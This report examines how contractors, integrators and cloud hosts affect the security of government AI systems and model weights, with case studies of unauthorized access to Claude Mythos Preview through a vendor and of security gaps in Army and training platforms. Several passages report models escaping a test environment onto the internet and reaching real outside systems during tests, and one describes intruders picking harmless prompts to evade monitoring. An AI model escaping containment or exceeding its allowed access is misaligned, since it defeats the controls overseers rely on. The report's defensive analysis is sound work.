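# Contractors and Integrators in the Security of Government AI Systems and Model Weights

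## Who handles a government AI system, and what can be stolen

A government AI system is a trained model together with the software, data and machines that let officials use it for public work, such as summarizing case files or searching satellite images. Few governments build all of this themselves. The developer is the company that trains the model, and the cloud host rents out the computers. An integrator combines models, data, software and cloud services into a system an agency can use. Integrators are a kind of contractor, a firm that a government pays under a contract. The US Defense Department relies on hundreds of thousands of private companies, according to GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, and these companies often keep sensitive government information on their own computers. Much of it is controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is not secret but which holders must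 protect under a law or policy.

Security specialists often call these suppliers the weak link. Whether that is fair depends first on what each firm can access, which is easiest to see by following a single question through the system.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a claims examiner at a federal benefits agency asks an AI assistant to summarize a disability claim. She types the question on an agency laptop, and the agency's sign-on system confirms who she is. The agency's administrators can read what is on that laptop, and so can any outside firm that provides remote support for it. In late 2024, the software firm BeyondTrust disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had compromised one of its remote support keys, which gave the group access to US Treasury workstations and some unclassified documents (MeriTalk, 2025).

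The question then goes to the integrator's application, where most of the handling takes place. The application uses its own account on the claims database to look up the file and copy the relevant passages. It then builds the prompt by adding these passages and the examiner's question to standing instructions that set the model's task and limits. Most applications also log each prompt and answer for debugging and audit. An engineer at the integrator with privileged access, which is the right to administer a system, can usually read every prompt and answer, rewrite the standing instructions and copy the log. The engineer can often also obtain the application's two keys, one for the database and one for the model. If a smaller firm runs the help desk or the testing, its staff may have these rights too.

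The application runs on the cloud host's machines. The agency or the integrator manages its part of the cloud through the control plane, the administrative layer where customers control accounts, machines and permissions. Anyone who takes over a control-plane account with broad rights can copy whole disks, add users or switch off logging without opening the application. The host's employees maintain the hardware and the software that divides it among customers. Encryption protects data on the disk and on the network, but an ordinary processor works on decrypted data, so a person with deep enough access to a running machine can read it. Confidential computing reduces this risk by processing data in an isolated area of the chip that the machine's administrators cannot read. More than 20 people from industry, government and research, consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore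 and colleagues, 2026), ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among areas of work on AI security.

The route ends at the model, whose weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, sit in the memory of specialized chips. The examiner and the integrator's application have only model access, meaning they can send requests to a model that someone else runs but do not hold its weights. The administrators of the machines that store the weights can copy them. The developer can also change what the model does by issuing a new version or filtering certain requests. When the summary comes back to the examiner, passages from one person's medical file may exist in the claims database, the integrator's log, the host's backups and, in some arrangements, the developer's records.

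### Three ways of supplying a model

An agency can send its requests to the developer's own service. The weights then stay with the developer, usually on machines it rents from a cloud company, and the developer can watch for misuse and close an account within minutes. However, the agency loses control of its prompts, and every vendor with a login at the developer effectively becomes a supplier to the agency. In 2026, unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor.

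Alternatively, a cloud host can run a copy of the model in a part of its cloud reserved for government data and accredited by officials. The Defense Department grades such clouds by impact level, with IL5 covering sensitive unclassified data and IL6 covering secret data. According to Scientific American, Anthropic made its model Claude available in late 2024 on a platform of the data-analysis company Palantir with a cloud security level up to "secret". This arrangement keeps prompts inside the government's cloud, but it puts the weights in one more place, and the developer may no longer be able to see how people use the model.

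Courts are now considering how much control a developer keeps over such a copy. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to accept "all lawful use" as the standard for its models. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that government lawyers argued the military and its vendors could not rely on a firm that might "pull the plug" because of its views on AI safety. Anthropic replied in its own filing that it has no visibility into Claude and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon has deployed it, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Newsday reported that Anthropic also said in the filing that it cannot manipulate the model inside classified networks. If Anthropic's account is right, a developer that cannot reach a deployed copy can neither sabotage it nor notice that someone is stealing it.

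The remaining option is to put the weights on machines that the agency or the integrator runs. No outside company then sees the prompts or can cut off the service. Security then depends on the people who administer those machines, and a small integrator may have very few of them. IBM found that 30% of breaches in 2026 involved data stored on the owner's premises, a larger share than for any other location, according to Security Management's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*. IBM attributes this to the owner's staff having to handle all the patching, physical security and access management themselves. These breaches cost an average of $4.56 million, the lowest of any storage location. The survey covered business data in general, so it is only a rough guide to what would happen to weights.

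Anyone may download a model with open weights, so a thief gains nothing by stealing a copy. That changes once an integrator has trained the model further on an agency's records. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, warns that adversaries who gain access to a model may be able to reconstruct personal data from its training. He also discusses who owns a system, which is a separate matter from where it runs. The Army uses the Maven Smart System, which Palantir owns and licenses to it, to analyze satellite images and drone footage. In Toh's view, such licensing gives the military little reason to learn enough to understand the system's risks.

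### What an intruder can take or change

The assets differ most in what the owner can still do after losing them.

| Asset | What a thief gains | What the owner can do afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A working copy of the model, free of the developer's filters and monitoring | Almost nothing; the copy keeps working |
| Model access | Use of the model while the login or key is valid | Cancel the login or key |
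| Prompts and outputs | What officials asked, the documents they attached and the answers | Stop further reading; the thief keeps what was copied |
| Connected data | Records in any database the application can search | Close the connection and warn the people concerned |
| Credentials | Passwords, keys and tokens that open the other assets | Replace them, once someone notices the theft |

Model weights are files. A thief who copies them leaves the originals in place and, with suitable chips, can run the model on a network that the developer will never see. Changing passwords does not affect the copy, and the developer cannot send it a correction. The thief can also train it further, which is a known way to remove a model's refusals of dangerous requests. The loss shrinks only as newer models overtake the stolen one. Someone who steals only access to the model depends on the developer's or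 host's machines for every answer, so canceling the key ends the misuse. But that person keeps whatever they have learned from the model, and enough of its answers can help to train an imitation.

Stolen prompts and records cannot be taken back either, but they contain a fixed amount of information, whereas the holder of a stolen model can keep using it to produce new work. This is the main reason specialists treat weights as a separate class. RAND, a US research institute, grades the protection of weights from SL1 to SL5 by the strongest attacker each level should stop. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights among their ten most important areas of work.

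An attacker can steal from a system by copying its contents, which leaves it working as before, or can tamper with it without taking anything out of the building. In the benefits agency, an intruder could add one line to the standing instructions so that the assistant plays down a certain kind of medical evidence, or could change the records that the application looks up. An attacker who reaches the training data earlier can poison it by planting examples that teach the model a hidden fault. Limits on how much data can leave a network help a good deal against the theft of weights, which are large files, but very little against a one-line edit. To guard against such edits, an agency needs approved reference copies to compare against and a record of who changed what. Gekker and colleagues put a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI assets at the top of their list. Toh explains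 that Section 1513 of the US defense policy act passed in December 2025 also covers the risk that someone might compromise, tamper with or steal training data.

### Contracts, approvals and borrowed controls

The prime contractor holds the contract with the agency, and subcontractors work for the prime. The agency normally has no contract with a subcontractor and so cannot give it orders. Instead, the agency's contract requires the prime to write the same security requirements into its agreements with subcontractors, who must do the same with theirs. This is called flow-down. It fails if a firm at any level leaves out a requirement or agrees to one it lacks the means to carry out, so someone has to check. In a self-assessment the firm scores its own security, and in a third-party assessment an accredited outside assessor scores it.

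Before the system goes live, an official signs an authorization to operate, a written decision that its remaining security risk is acceptable. Much of the evidence for that decision comes from control inheritance, in which an integrator counts a supplier's security measures toward its own system. If the cloud host guards its buildings and encrypts its disks, the integrator does not have to prove those protections again. This avoids much duplicated work, but a fault at the host weakens every system that inherits its measures. Those measures also don't cover the integrator's own choices, such as how many engineers get administrator accounts.

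GAO's *Selected Agencies Need to Better Protect Cloud Data* (2026) describes how the division of labor between provider and customer depends on the type of cloud service. With software as a service, such as an ordinary chat assistant, the provider manages everything up to the finished application. With platform as a service, the provider manages the machines, operating system and programming tools, and the customer builds the application. An integrator that builds on a hosted model is roughly in the customer's position here. With infrastructure as a service, the customer manages the operating system and everything above it, as an integrator would if it loaded weights onto rented machines. Under all three types, federal law requires the agency's security program to cover systems that other organizations run on its behalf.

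GAO tested how four agencies carry out that duty on two cloud systems each. The agencies had fully carried out continuous monitoring, the routine review of a system's security after approval, for three of the eight systems. They had complete incident-handling procedures for three and adequate service agreements with the provider for five. Only the Transportation Department met every requirement on both of its systems. The State Department could not show that it had reviewed the security reports from one of its providers. Veterans Affairs had a policy on audit logs, the records of who did what in a system, but gave no evidence that it collected or read them. The Small Business Administration never produced a signed security plan for one system. GAO cautions that results from four agencies cannot be generalized to the whole government. It also marked a practice down whenever an agency could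 not document it, so agencies may have done some of the work without recording it. Even so, for most of these systems, the agency could not fully show that it was monitoring a supplier whose controls it relied on.

### How often a supplier is involved

The US telecommunications company Verizon publishes the best-known count of breaches, pooling cases from police forces, forensic firms, law firms and insurers. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers November 2024 to October 2025. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that third parties were involved in 48% of the more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. The share was 30% in the previous edition and 15% in the one before, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025).

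The third-party share, nearly half of all breaches, covers more than data lost by contractors. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* lists the kinds of case that Verizon counts. In some, the attacker broke into a vendor that was storing the victim's data, or went through a vendor with a connection to the victim's network. In others, the attacker got in through software that the victim had bought and ran on its own machines, such as SolarWinds's network tools. Software flaws are now the most common way into a network, accounting for 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier, and they may explain some of the rise in the third-party share. Verizon traces many of the third-party breaches to missing multifactor login or to accounts with more rights than they needed, and a customer can often insist on fixing both.

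Third parties were involved in a below-average share of breaches at government agencies. The share was 36% of 2,410 breaches in public administration and 32% of 1,438 in healthcare. One likely reason is that agencies cause so many breaches themselves. Insiders were behind 44% of those in public administration, and Verizon singles out letters and messages sent to the wrong person. Verizon also warns that reporting rules affect its comparisons between industries. A contractor that loses personal data often has a legal duty to notify the people affected, and US defense contractors must report cyber incidents to the Defense Department, while an intrusion into an agency's own classified network may never become public. This makes contractors look worse than they are compared with agencies. However, Verizon counts an event as a breach only when data has demonstrably reached an unauthorized party,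 so tampering with an AI system would not appear unless the intruder also took data.

The share of harm attributed to third parties also depends on whether a report counts people or breaches. *Attacks on Tech Firms Behind Most Third-Party Data Breach Victims* (Coker, 2026) reports the advisory firm Kroll's finding that 69% of data breach victims in the past year were affected through a third party. Kroll counts people, while Verizon counts breaches, and a single breach at a supplier that keeps records for many clients can expose millions of people. This raises the third-party share of victims well above the third-party share of breaches.

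The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency also inspects firms that hold classified information. In fiscal year 2025 it carried out more than 4,600 security reviews and recorded 815 violations and over 1,000 open vulnerabilities, according to ExecutiveGov's summary of a GAO audit. A violation is a broken rule and may not involve an intruder, so these figures are a better measure of how well firms follow security rules than of theft.

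None of these figures gives the chance that a particular supplier will suffer a breach in a particular year, which is what an agency would most like to know. An assumed figure shows how the risk adds up. Say an agency's AI system depends on 20 suppliers and each has a 3% chance of compromise in a year. The chance that a given supplier gets through the year safely is 0.97. If the risks are independent, the chance that all 20 do is 0.97 multiplied by itself 20 times, or 0.54, and the chance of at least one compromise is

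1 − 0.97^20 ≈ 0.46.

Halving each supplier's risk to 1.5% brings the result down to 26%, and so does keeping the 3% and halving the number of suppliers.

An annual breach rate of 3% may be too low for large firms. SecurityScorecard (2025), a company that sells security ratings, found that 35% of the top 100 federal contractors had suffered publicly reported breaches. At 3% a year, a group of firms would take about 14 years to reach that level. SecurityScorecard also found that 28% had at least one malware infection or compromised device in the past year, although one infected laptop is much less serious than a stolen database.

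The assumption that suppliers are compromised independently is the weaker one. Suppliers share cloud hosts, login services and software, so one intrusion can reach many of them together. In 2025 attackers stole access tokens from Drift, a sales chat tool of the firm Salesloft, and used them to take data that Drift's customers kept with another company, Salesforce. Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* (2026) reports that Verizon considers it a textbook case. Suppose each supplier's total risk in the example stays at 3%, but 2 points of it come from one shared service whose failure compromises all 20. The chance of at least one compromise then falls from 46% to about 20%, while the chance of losing all 20 in the same year rises from practically zero to 2%. An agency that looked only at the first number would think itself safer, but it would have no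 unaffected supplier to turn to if the shared service failed.

Most of the 20 suppliers will never have access to the weights or the claims database. If only three have privileged access, the same 3% chance for each gives a 9% yearly chance that an attacker compromises at least one of them.

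## Claude Mythos Preview: unauthorized access through a vendor

An agency that relies on a developer also relies on the developer's vendors, such as firms that test models or prepare training data, and it seldom knows who those vendors are. In April 2026, a small group of hobbyists reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for public release, through one member's work for such a firm. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, reportedly had access to the same model.

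### Why Anthropic limited the model to partners

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. According to a letter from 35 members of the House of Representatives, published in May by the Office of Rep. Latta (2026), the company reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, in every major operating system and web browser. The company also reported that the model could combine several flaws into one attack and help people without expertise find them. On the day of the announcement, more than 99% of the flaws still had no patch. According to Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Cybersecurity Tool* (2026), the model had also broken out of a closed test environment and found a way onto the internet in tests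 before release.

Anthropic gave about 40 technology firms, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, access to Claude Mythos Preview through a program called Project Glasswing. AFP's *Anthropic probes unauthorised access to Mythos AI model* (2026) explains that the aim was to give these firms a head start. A public release would have let attackers look for the same flaws the firms were still fixing. Limited release loses its value once attackers have a comparable model. Leodex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing* reports Anthropic's warning that competitors might release one within six to twelve months.

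Mozilla used the head start to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser with a preview of the model, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Others thought Anthropic was overstating the danger. Sam Altman, who runs its rival OpenAI, called the company's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", and more than 100 security experts and executives later wrote that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at such tasks.

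US agencies were early users, even though the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to Hart (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos breach was humiliating*, the NSA and other agencies, not named in the accounts cited here, reportedly had access in April, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks, did not. On April 16, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the White House was negotiating wider federal use. By the end of the month, the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the designation, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

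In June the public learned what some of this use involved. A US official said that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems* (2026). Senator Mark Warner had earlier made the stronger claim, at a hearing, that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, citing the general who heads the NSA. The NSA declined to comment. Either version suggests that a hostile user of the model could do considerable harm.

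### The breach at Mercor

The events began before the launch, with Trivy, a tool that scans software for known vulnerabilities. In late March 2026 a hacking group known as TeamPCP compromised Trivy through a badly configured automated job on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to BeyondMachines' *Mercor AI Startup Hit by Supply Chain Attack via LiteLLM Compromise*. This gave the group the token for publishing new versions of LiteLLM, a free software library that lets programs send requests to many companies' AI models.

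TeamPCP used the token to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. Both versions were available only briefly, according to VPN Central's *Mercor confirms cyberattack tied to LiteLLM compromise*. They searched the machines that installed them for login keys, cloud credentials, files of stored passwords and the keys that programs use to reach AI models. Machines with LiteLLM are likely to hold AI model keys because the library needs them to connect programs to the models.

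Mercor, a startup that supplies AI developers with people to produce and check training data, was one of the companies affected. At the end of March, it confirmed a security incident tied to LiteLLM and said its security team had "moved promptly" to contain it, The Record reported. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), Mercor was the first organization to publicly acknowledge being hit by the campaign. The extortion gang Lapsus$ had already listed Mercor on its leak site, where it claimed to have taken about four terabytes of data, including 939 gigabytes of source code, and put the data up for auction. Lapsus$ said the data included user accounts, credentials and secret keys, according to SecurityWeek, but Mercor had not confirmed any of these claims. OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), an automatically generated summary,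 reports that Meta halted its work with Mercor.

Contractual flow-down would have done little against the first two steps. Anyone can download LiteLLM or Trivy without signing a contract, so agencies and developers have no contract through which to impose security requirements on the people who maintain them. Mercor did have contracts with developers, and it could have held back new versions of the software it used until someone had checked them. A delay of a few days would probably have been enough, because the malicious versions were available only briefly.

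### From launch day to Bloomberg's report

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported the access on April 21, relying on documents and an anonymous person who feared reprisal. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes it at length. The users belonged to a private channel on the chat service Discord whose members look for information about unreleased AI models, partly with bots that search GitHub and other sites for details that companies have left exposed. One member had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models for a company that Bloomberg did not name. This work gave the member permission to use Anthropic models and the software for evaluating them.

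The group then guessed the online location of Mythos from the format Anthropic used for its models' addresses. The source said the Mercor breach had revealed this format. The guess was right, and the group gained access on the day of the announcement. Its members used Mythos regularly for the next two weeks. They avoided prompts about cybersecurity and gave the model tasks such as building simple websites, partly so that Anthropic would not notice. The source said they could also use many other unreleased Anthropic models. The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and it still had access when the story came out, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

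These claims do not all have the same support.

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Mercor suffered a breach linked to LiteLLM | Mercor's own confirmation |
| Thieves took about four terabytes from Mercor | The claim of Lapsus$, which was selling the data |
| The group could use Mythos in April | Screenshots and a live demonstration for Bloomberg |
| Access began on the day of the announcement | Bloomberg's source, and possibly the documents it saw |
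| The address format came from the Mercor breach | Bloomberg's source |
| Nobody in the group used Mythos for hacking | Bloomberg's source; Anthropic's logs could confirm or refute it |
| The access stayed within one vendor's environment | Anthropic's statement that it had no evidence to the contrary |

A demonstration in April proves that the group had access at that moment, but not what its members had typed during the previous two weeks. They also had a strong incentive to describe themselves as harmless.

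Reports disagree on when the model launched and when the group gained access. Breached.company's *Mythos Inside* gives April 10 as launch day, but April 7 has the best support. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its risk assessment of the model, carries that date, and the House members' letter gives it for the announcement. Schappert (2026), in *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking*, places the access in February, while Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, places it "just days after" the release. February cannot be right if the group learned the address format from the Mercor breach, which happened in late March.

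Reports also differ on how the group logged in. Security Boulevard describes shared accounts and keys that belonged to authorized contractors. Tom's Hardware reports that the worker got in first and then gave colleagues access to the model. Breached.company writes that the worker's credentials "still functioned", which suggests the job had ended, while the passages on Slashdot describe a permission the person still has.

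Anthropic said that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web reported that the company had no evidence that the access had affected its own systems or reached beyond that environment. Anthropic said this at the start of its inquiry, so it could still have found such evidence later. The inquiry was still open on May 27, according to *Anthropic investigation opened after Mythos accessed by Discord group* (Harris, 2026). Anthropic does not appear to have published a conclusion since, and neither the vendor's name nor the exact access path is public.

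### What the group had, and what it did not have

The House members' letter describes the incident as "not model-weight theft". The group could only use the model, and nobody has suggested that it copied the weights, so Anthropic could end the misuse by canceling a login or changing a permission.

However, two weeks of access to the model could have done lasting damage. Almost none of the flaws that Mythos had found had a patch on April 7. A criminal group with the same access could have used the model to find flaws in widely used software and kept any working attacks after its login was canceled. The damage would have been greatest in the first weeks, before the partners had made their repairs, which is when the hobbyists got in.

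Access also allows distillation, which means training an imitation on a model's answers. The House members cite a White House memorandum of April 23 warning that foreign organizations, mainly in China, were distilling American models on an industrial scale through proxy accounts. A few people building websites would not collect nearly enough answers for this. But a contractor's login would suit such a campaign, because its requests would seem to come from a firm that Anthropic had approved.

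The accounts contain no indication that the group saw prompts from the NSA or any other agency. The government stood to lose its head start, because outsiders also had access to the model that could find vulnerabilities in its classified systems.

### Which ordinary measures would have stopped it

According to Bloomberg's source, the member had a legitimate login and the group guessed the address. If that is accurate, Anthropic's system verified the user's identity but not their right to use this model. Shane Fry of RunSafe Security similarly said in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* that the users had got in "reportedly by just changing a model name". Checking requests against a separate list of accounts approved for Mythos would have blocked this one even with the correct address. This would follow the principle of least privilege,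 under which each account can reach only what its user needs. The group's claim to have used other unreleased models would fit the same gap, but Anthropic has not confirmed this explanation of the access.

An unguessable address would also have defeated the method that the group described. A name ending in 16 random letters and digits has 36^16, or about 8 × 10^24, possible forms, which is far too many to try. But the developer must give the address to every partner, and the partners' engineers will copy it into code and documents. The group's bots were searching for such material, and the thieves at Mercor had apparently found some. A random address therefore only delays discovery, and the developer needs to be able to replace it quickly.

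Per-person credentials would have made more difference if Security Boulevard is right about shared accounts and keys than if the member used a personal login. When ten people use one key, investigators cannot tell from the log which of them passed it to a friend, and canceling it also cuts off the other nine. With individual logins, an account in use from several homes at once stands out.

Device checks would probably have kept out most of the group. With these checks, the service accepts logins only from computers that the vendor or the developer has registered, so a password or key does not work on a private laptop. The member could still have typed requests for the others on a registered machine, or relayed their requests through it, but that would have been more work and easier to trace. Because the model was restricted to a few dozen organizations, registering the machines would have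 taken little work.

Prompt removal of access would have helped only if the member's contract had ended. Breached.company implies that it had, in which case closing the account on the last working day would have prevented what followed. If the member was still evaluating models for the vendor, the vendor would have had no reason to remove access. Credentials that expire after a few hours limit the usefulness of a stolen key, but a current worker can get a new one.

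Monitoring gave Anthropic the most chances to catch the intrusion. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher whom Hart interviewed, pointed out that the company can "log and track model use" and that a highly limited rollout should have made intruders easier to spot. The group avoided prompts about hacking to escape one kind of monitoring, but a daily comparison of the organizations using Mythos with those Anthropic had approved would still have exposed it, because that check does not depend on what users type. A reporter nonetheless learned of the access before Anthropic announced any sign of it.

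Anthropic can search its records on a large scale. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs that the company's models had reached the internet during tests. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. An earlier, narrower search of about 141,000 transcripts had left out a set that belonged in it and missed one of the four incidents. A developer can have complete logs and still overlook an intrusion if nobody knows which logs to search.

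The remaining measure is to limit what a vendor's environment can reach. Anthropic said it found no sign that the group had moved from the vendor's environment into its own systems, which suggests that this boundary held. Techopedia's *Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim* similarly links the activity to an external development platform, separate from the service that ordinary customers use. But the group didn't need to enter Anthropic's own systems, because it could already reach the most sensitive model from the vendor's environment. An evaluation firm needs access to the models it is evaluating until the evaluation ends. If this vendor had no assignment involving Mythos, Anthropic could have blocked all access to the model from the vendor's environment.

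Vendor environments also failed Anthropic in the four incidents covered by the September assessment, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One evaluation partner had built all the tests, and a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet while their instructions described a simulation. No public information links that partner to the April case, but both cases show that firms testing dangerous models need controls close to the developer's own, and that the developer has to verify them.

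Most of these measures are cheap and familiar. The group also relied on well-known techniques, according to IANS Research's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). An approved-access list for the model would probably have blocked the group, and a daily check of the model's users would probably have cut the access from two weeks to a day or so. This judgment rests on the group's own description of its method. If the group had used a stolen administrator's password, for example, different defenses would have been needed.

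### Whether a leak was inevitable

David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, was not surprised. "It was bound to happen," he told Quiroz-Gutierrez. About 40 companies had access, so thousands of people probably did, and every addition made it more likely that somebody would pass the model to an outsider. An assumed figure shows the force of the argument. Say 3,000 people can use the model and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of letting an outsider in during a given month. The chance that at least one does so is

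1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^3,000 ≈ 0.78.

With five times as many people, it rises above 99.9%. Careful vetting lowers each person's chance but cannot bring it to zero.

Lindner concluded that if a random online forum could get the model, China must already have it. He offered no evidence, and none has become public.

Hart replies that this failure was foreseeable. The Mercor breach was public a week before the launch, so Anthropic could have assumed that outsiders knew its address format. Guessing addresses is a standard technique, and Olejnik called the failure "entirely imaginable" and said the industry has dealt with this kind of problem for 20 years. Pia Hüsch of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, accepted that no company is ever completely secure, but still considered the episode humiliating for Anthropic because such an unsophisticated attempt succeeded so quickly.

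Hart's argument is stronger for the April case. Lindner's argument concerns the thousands of people at the partner companies, but the leak apparently came through a contractor who evaluated models and had no known role in Project Glasswing. It also happened on the first day, before the number of users could have had much effect. Even if some leak was inevitable, Anthropic could influence how soon it came and how long it lasted. Both matter in a program meant to give defenders a head start of a few months. A leak that the developer notices within an hour barely reduces that head start, while one that a foreign intelligence service quietly exploits for months can eliminate it.

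Lindner's point carries more weight as more organizations gain access. In late April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organizations, which would have made roughly 120 in total, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. On June 2 Anthropic went ahead with a larger expansion, adding 150 organizations in 15 countries for a total of about 200, as Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports. In May the House members had asked for a voluntary federal framework for such access, including how developers secure vendor environments and revoke access after misuse.

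Later in June the government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic switched both off for every customer, according to the Associated Press. A developer can apply such an order more narrowly only if it, or the organizations it supplies, can identify the person using each login.

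## Defense: an Army prototype, a training vendor and the Air Force cloud

A service has to confirm who a user is (authentication) and check what that user may see (authorization). In the Mythos case, Anthropic's system apparently confirmed the user's identity but skipped an authorization check. Contractors for the US military left a similar gap in two other systems, a battlefield network for the Army and an online training platform. In November 2026, Reuters reported that hackers had reached the administrative layer of the Air Force's main cloud platform, where administrators set everyone else's rights.

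### The Army's battlefield network

The Army wants Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) to bring its many separate battlefield systems together. The Defense Post describes NGC2 as a platform that shares data in real time among soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders, with planning tools and communication apps that troops use on wireless tablets. In July 2025 the Army awarded about $100 million to Anduril, which makes drones and defense software, to build a prototype. Anduril's partners were Govini, Instant Connect Enterprise, Microsoft, Palantir, Research Innovations and Striveworks, according to Inside Defense's *Army hands Anduril $100 million OTA for NGC2 prototype*.

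The award was an other transaction agreement, a contract that falls outside most federal procurement rules. The standard defense security clauses apply only if the two sides write them in. The main attraction of such agreements is speed. In the U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award*, Jesse Tolleson, then the acting assistant secretary for acquisition, said the award showed that the Army could move "faster, smarter, and in step with innovation". A battalion had already tried NGC2 at Fort Irwin, California, in March, and the next step was a larger experiment with the 4th Infantry Division.

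On September 5, before that experiment, Gabriele Chiulli signed an internal memo on the prototype's security. Chiulli was chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer and an authorizing official, who grants or withholds authorization to operate. Breaking Defense first reported the memo, and Reuters followed on October 3. According to dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2*, Chiulli found "critical deficiencies" in basic security controls. Chiulli concluded that the Army should treat the prototype as "very high risk", according to Reuters' *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025).

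The findings concerned user permissions, activity logs and software from outside firms. Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'* reports that any authorized user had unrestricted access to the data. A soldier who tracks fuel needs stock levels and convoy routes but not intelligence on enemy positions. Normally, each piece of data is labeled, and a user's role determines which data they can open. Without such rules, an enemy who captured an unlocked tablet or stole the most junior user's password would see as much as a commander.

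The prototype also kept no record of what users did. An activity log lets a security team notice a fuel clerk's account reading target lists at three in the morning, and after an intrusion it helps investigators work out what the intruder read. Without a log, commanders have to either assume the enemy has seen everything and change their plans, or take the chance that it has not.

Several of the applications from other firms had high-severity vulnerabilities. Mike Stone of Reuters reported that Chiulli had concluded the Army could not verify that the software was secure. Such an application runs inside the network, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in it may not need a password. Chiulli described the combined result of the faults as the "likelihood of an adversary gaining persistent undetectable access". An attacker could enter through a weak application, read whatever the platform held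 and stay there undetected, because nobody would have a record of the activity.

These faults matter more on a platform that hosts AI models. If an assistant searches data through an account that can open everything, it can answer any soldier's question from any document, including ones the soldier would never have known to look for. The developers can prevent this only by making the assistant apply each user's permissions, and the prototype had no per-user permissions to apply.

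Neither the Army nor the companies denied that the review had found faults. Anduril told Reuters the memo was "an outdated snapshot, not the current state of the program", and that the team had dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development, according to BNN Bloomberg (2025). Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the teams had resolved most of the problems within days or weeks and that one application still needed work.

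According to Particle.news' *Army Memo Labels AndurilPalantir Battlefield Network Prototype 'Very High Risk'*, Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform and that the team had mitigated the identified issues immediately. Even if both statements are true, they don't show that the prototype was secure. A vulnerability is a specific flaw in code, and the high-severity ones were in third-party applications. The open permissions and missing logs were gaps in the system the team had assembled, and they would exist even if every component had no coding errors. The integrator, in this case Anduril, is responsible for making sure that somebody closes such gaps.

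It is harder to judge how far the repairs went, because the evidence comes from the Army and the companies, all of which wanted the program to continue, and no outside tester appears to have published results on the repaired system. The claimed speed is plausible for logging, which engineers can often switch on in days. Permissions usually take longer, because officers have to decide which roles need which data across a whole division. A fix within weeks may have put the permission system in place before anyone had written all its rules.

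The Army kept Anduril, choosing its Lattice software in June 2026 as the common layer to carry NGC2's data, applications and AI models. The software comes under a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. The choice suggests that officials were satisfied with the repairs, although the Army also had other reasons to stay with a vendor whose software it had already tested with its units.

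### Schemata and the missing wall between customers

Schemata, a much smaller supplier, sells an AI-powered training platform on which sailors, soldiers and airmen practice in 3D simulations. It holds $3.4 million in Defense Department contracts, according to CyberScoop's *A DOD contractor's API flaw exposed military course data*, and in May 2025 it announced $5 million in venture funding.

Like most online services, the platform is multi-tenant, which means that many customers share one application. Each customer, or tenant, sees what looks like a private system, but the records may sit side by side in the same database. A course might carry a label such as "organization 14". When a user opens the list of courses, the browser sends a request to the service's application programming interface (API), through which other programs ask it for data. The server should then take three steps:

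1. Confirm from the login session who the user is and which organization the user belongs to.
2. Check that the user's role permits a request for this kind of record.
3. Return only the records that carry the label of the user's own organization.

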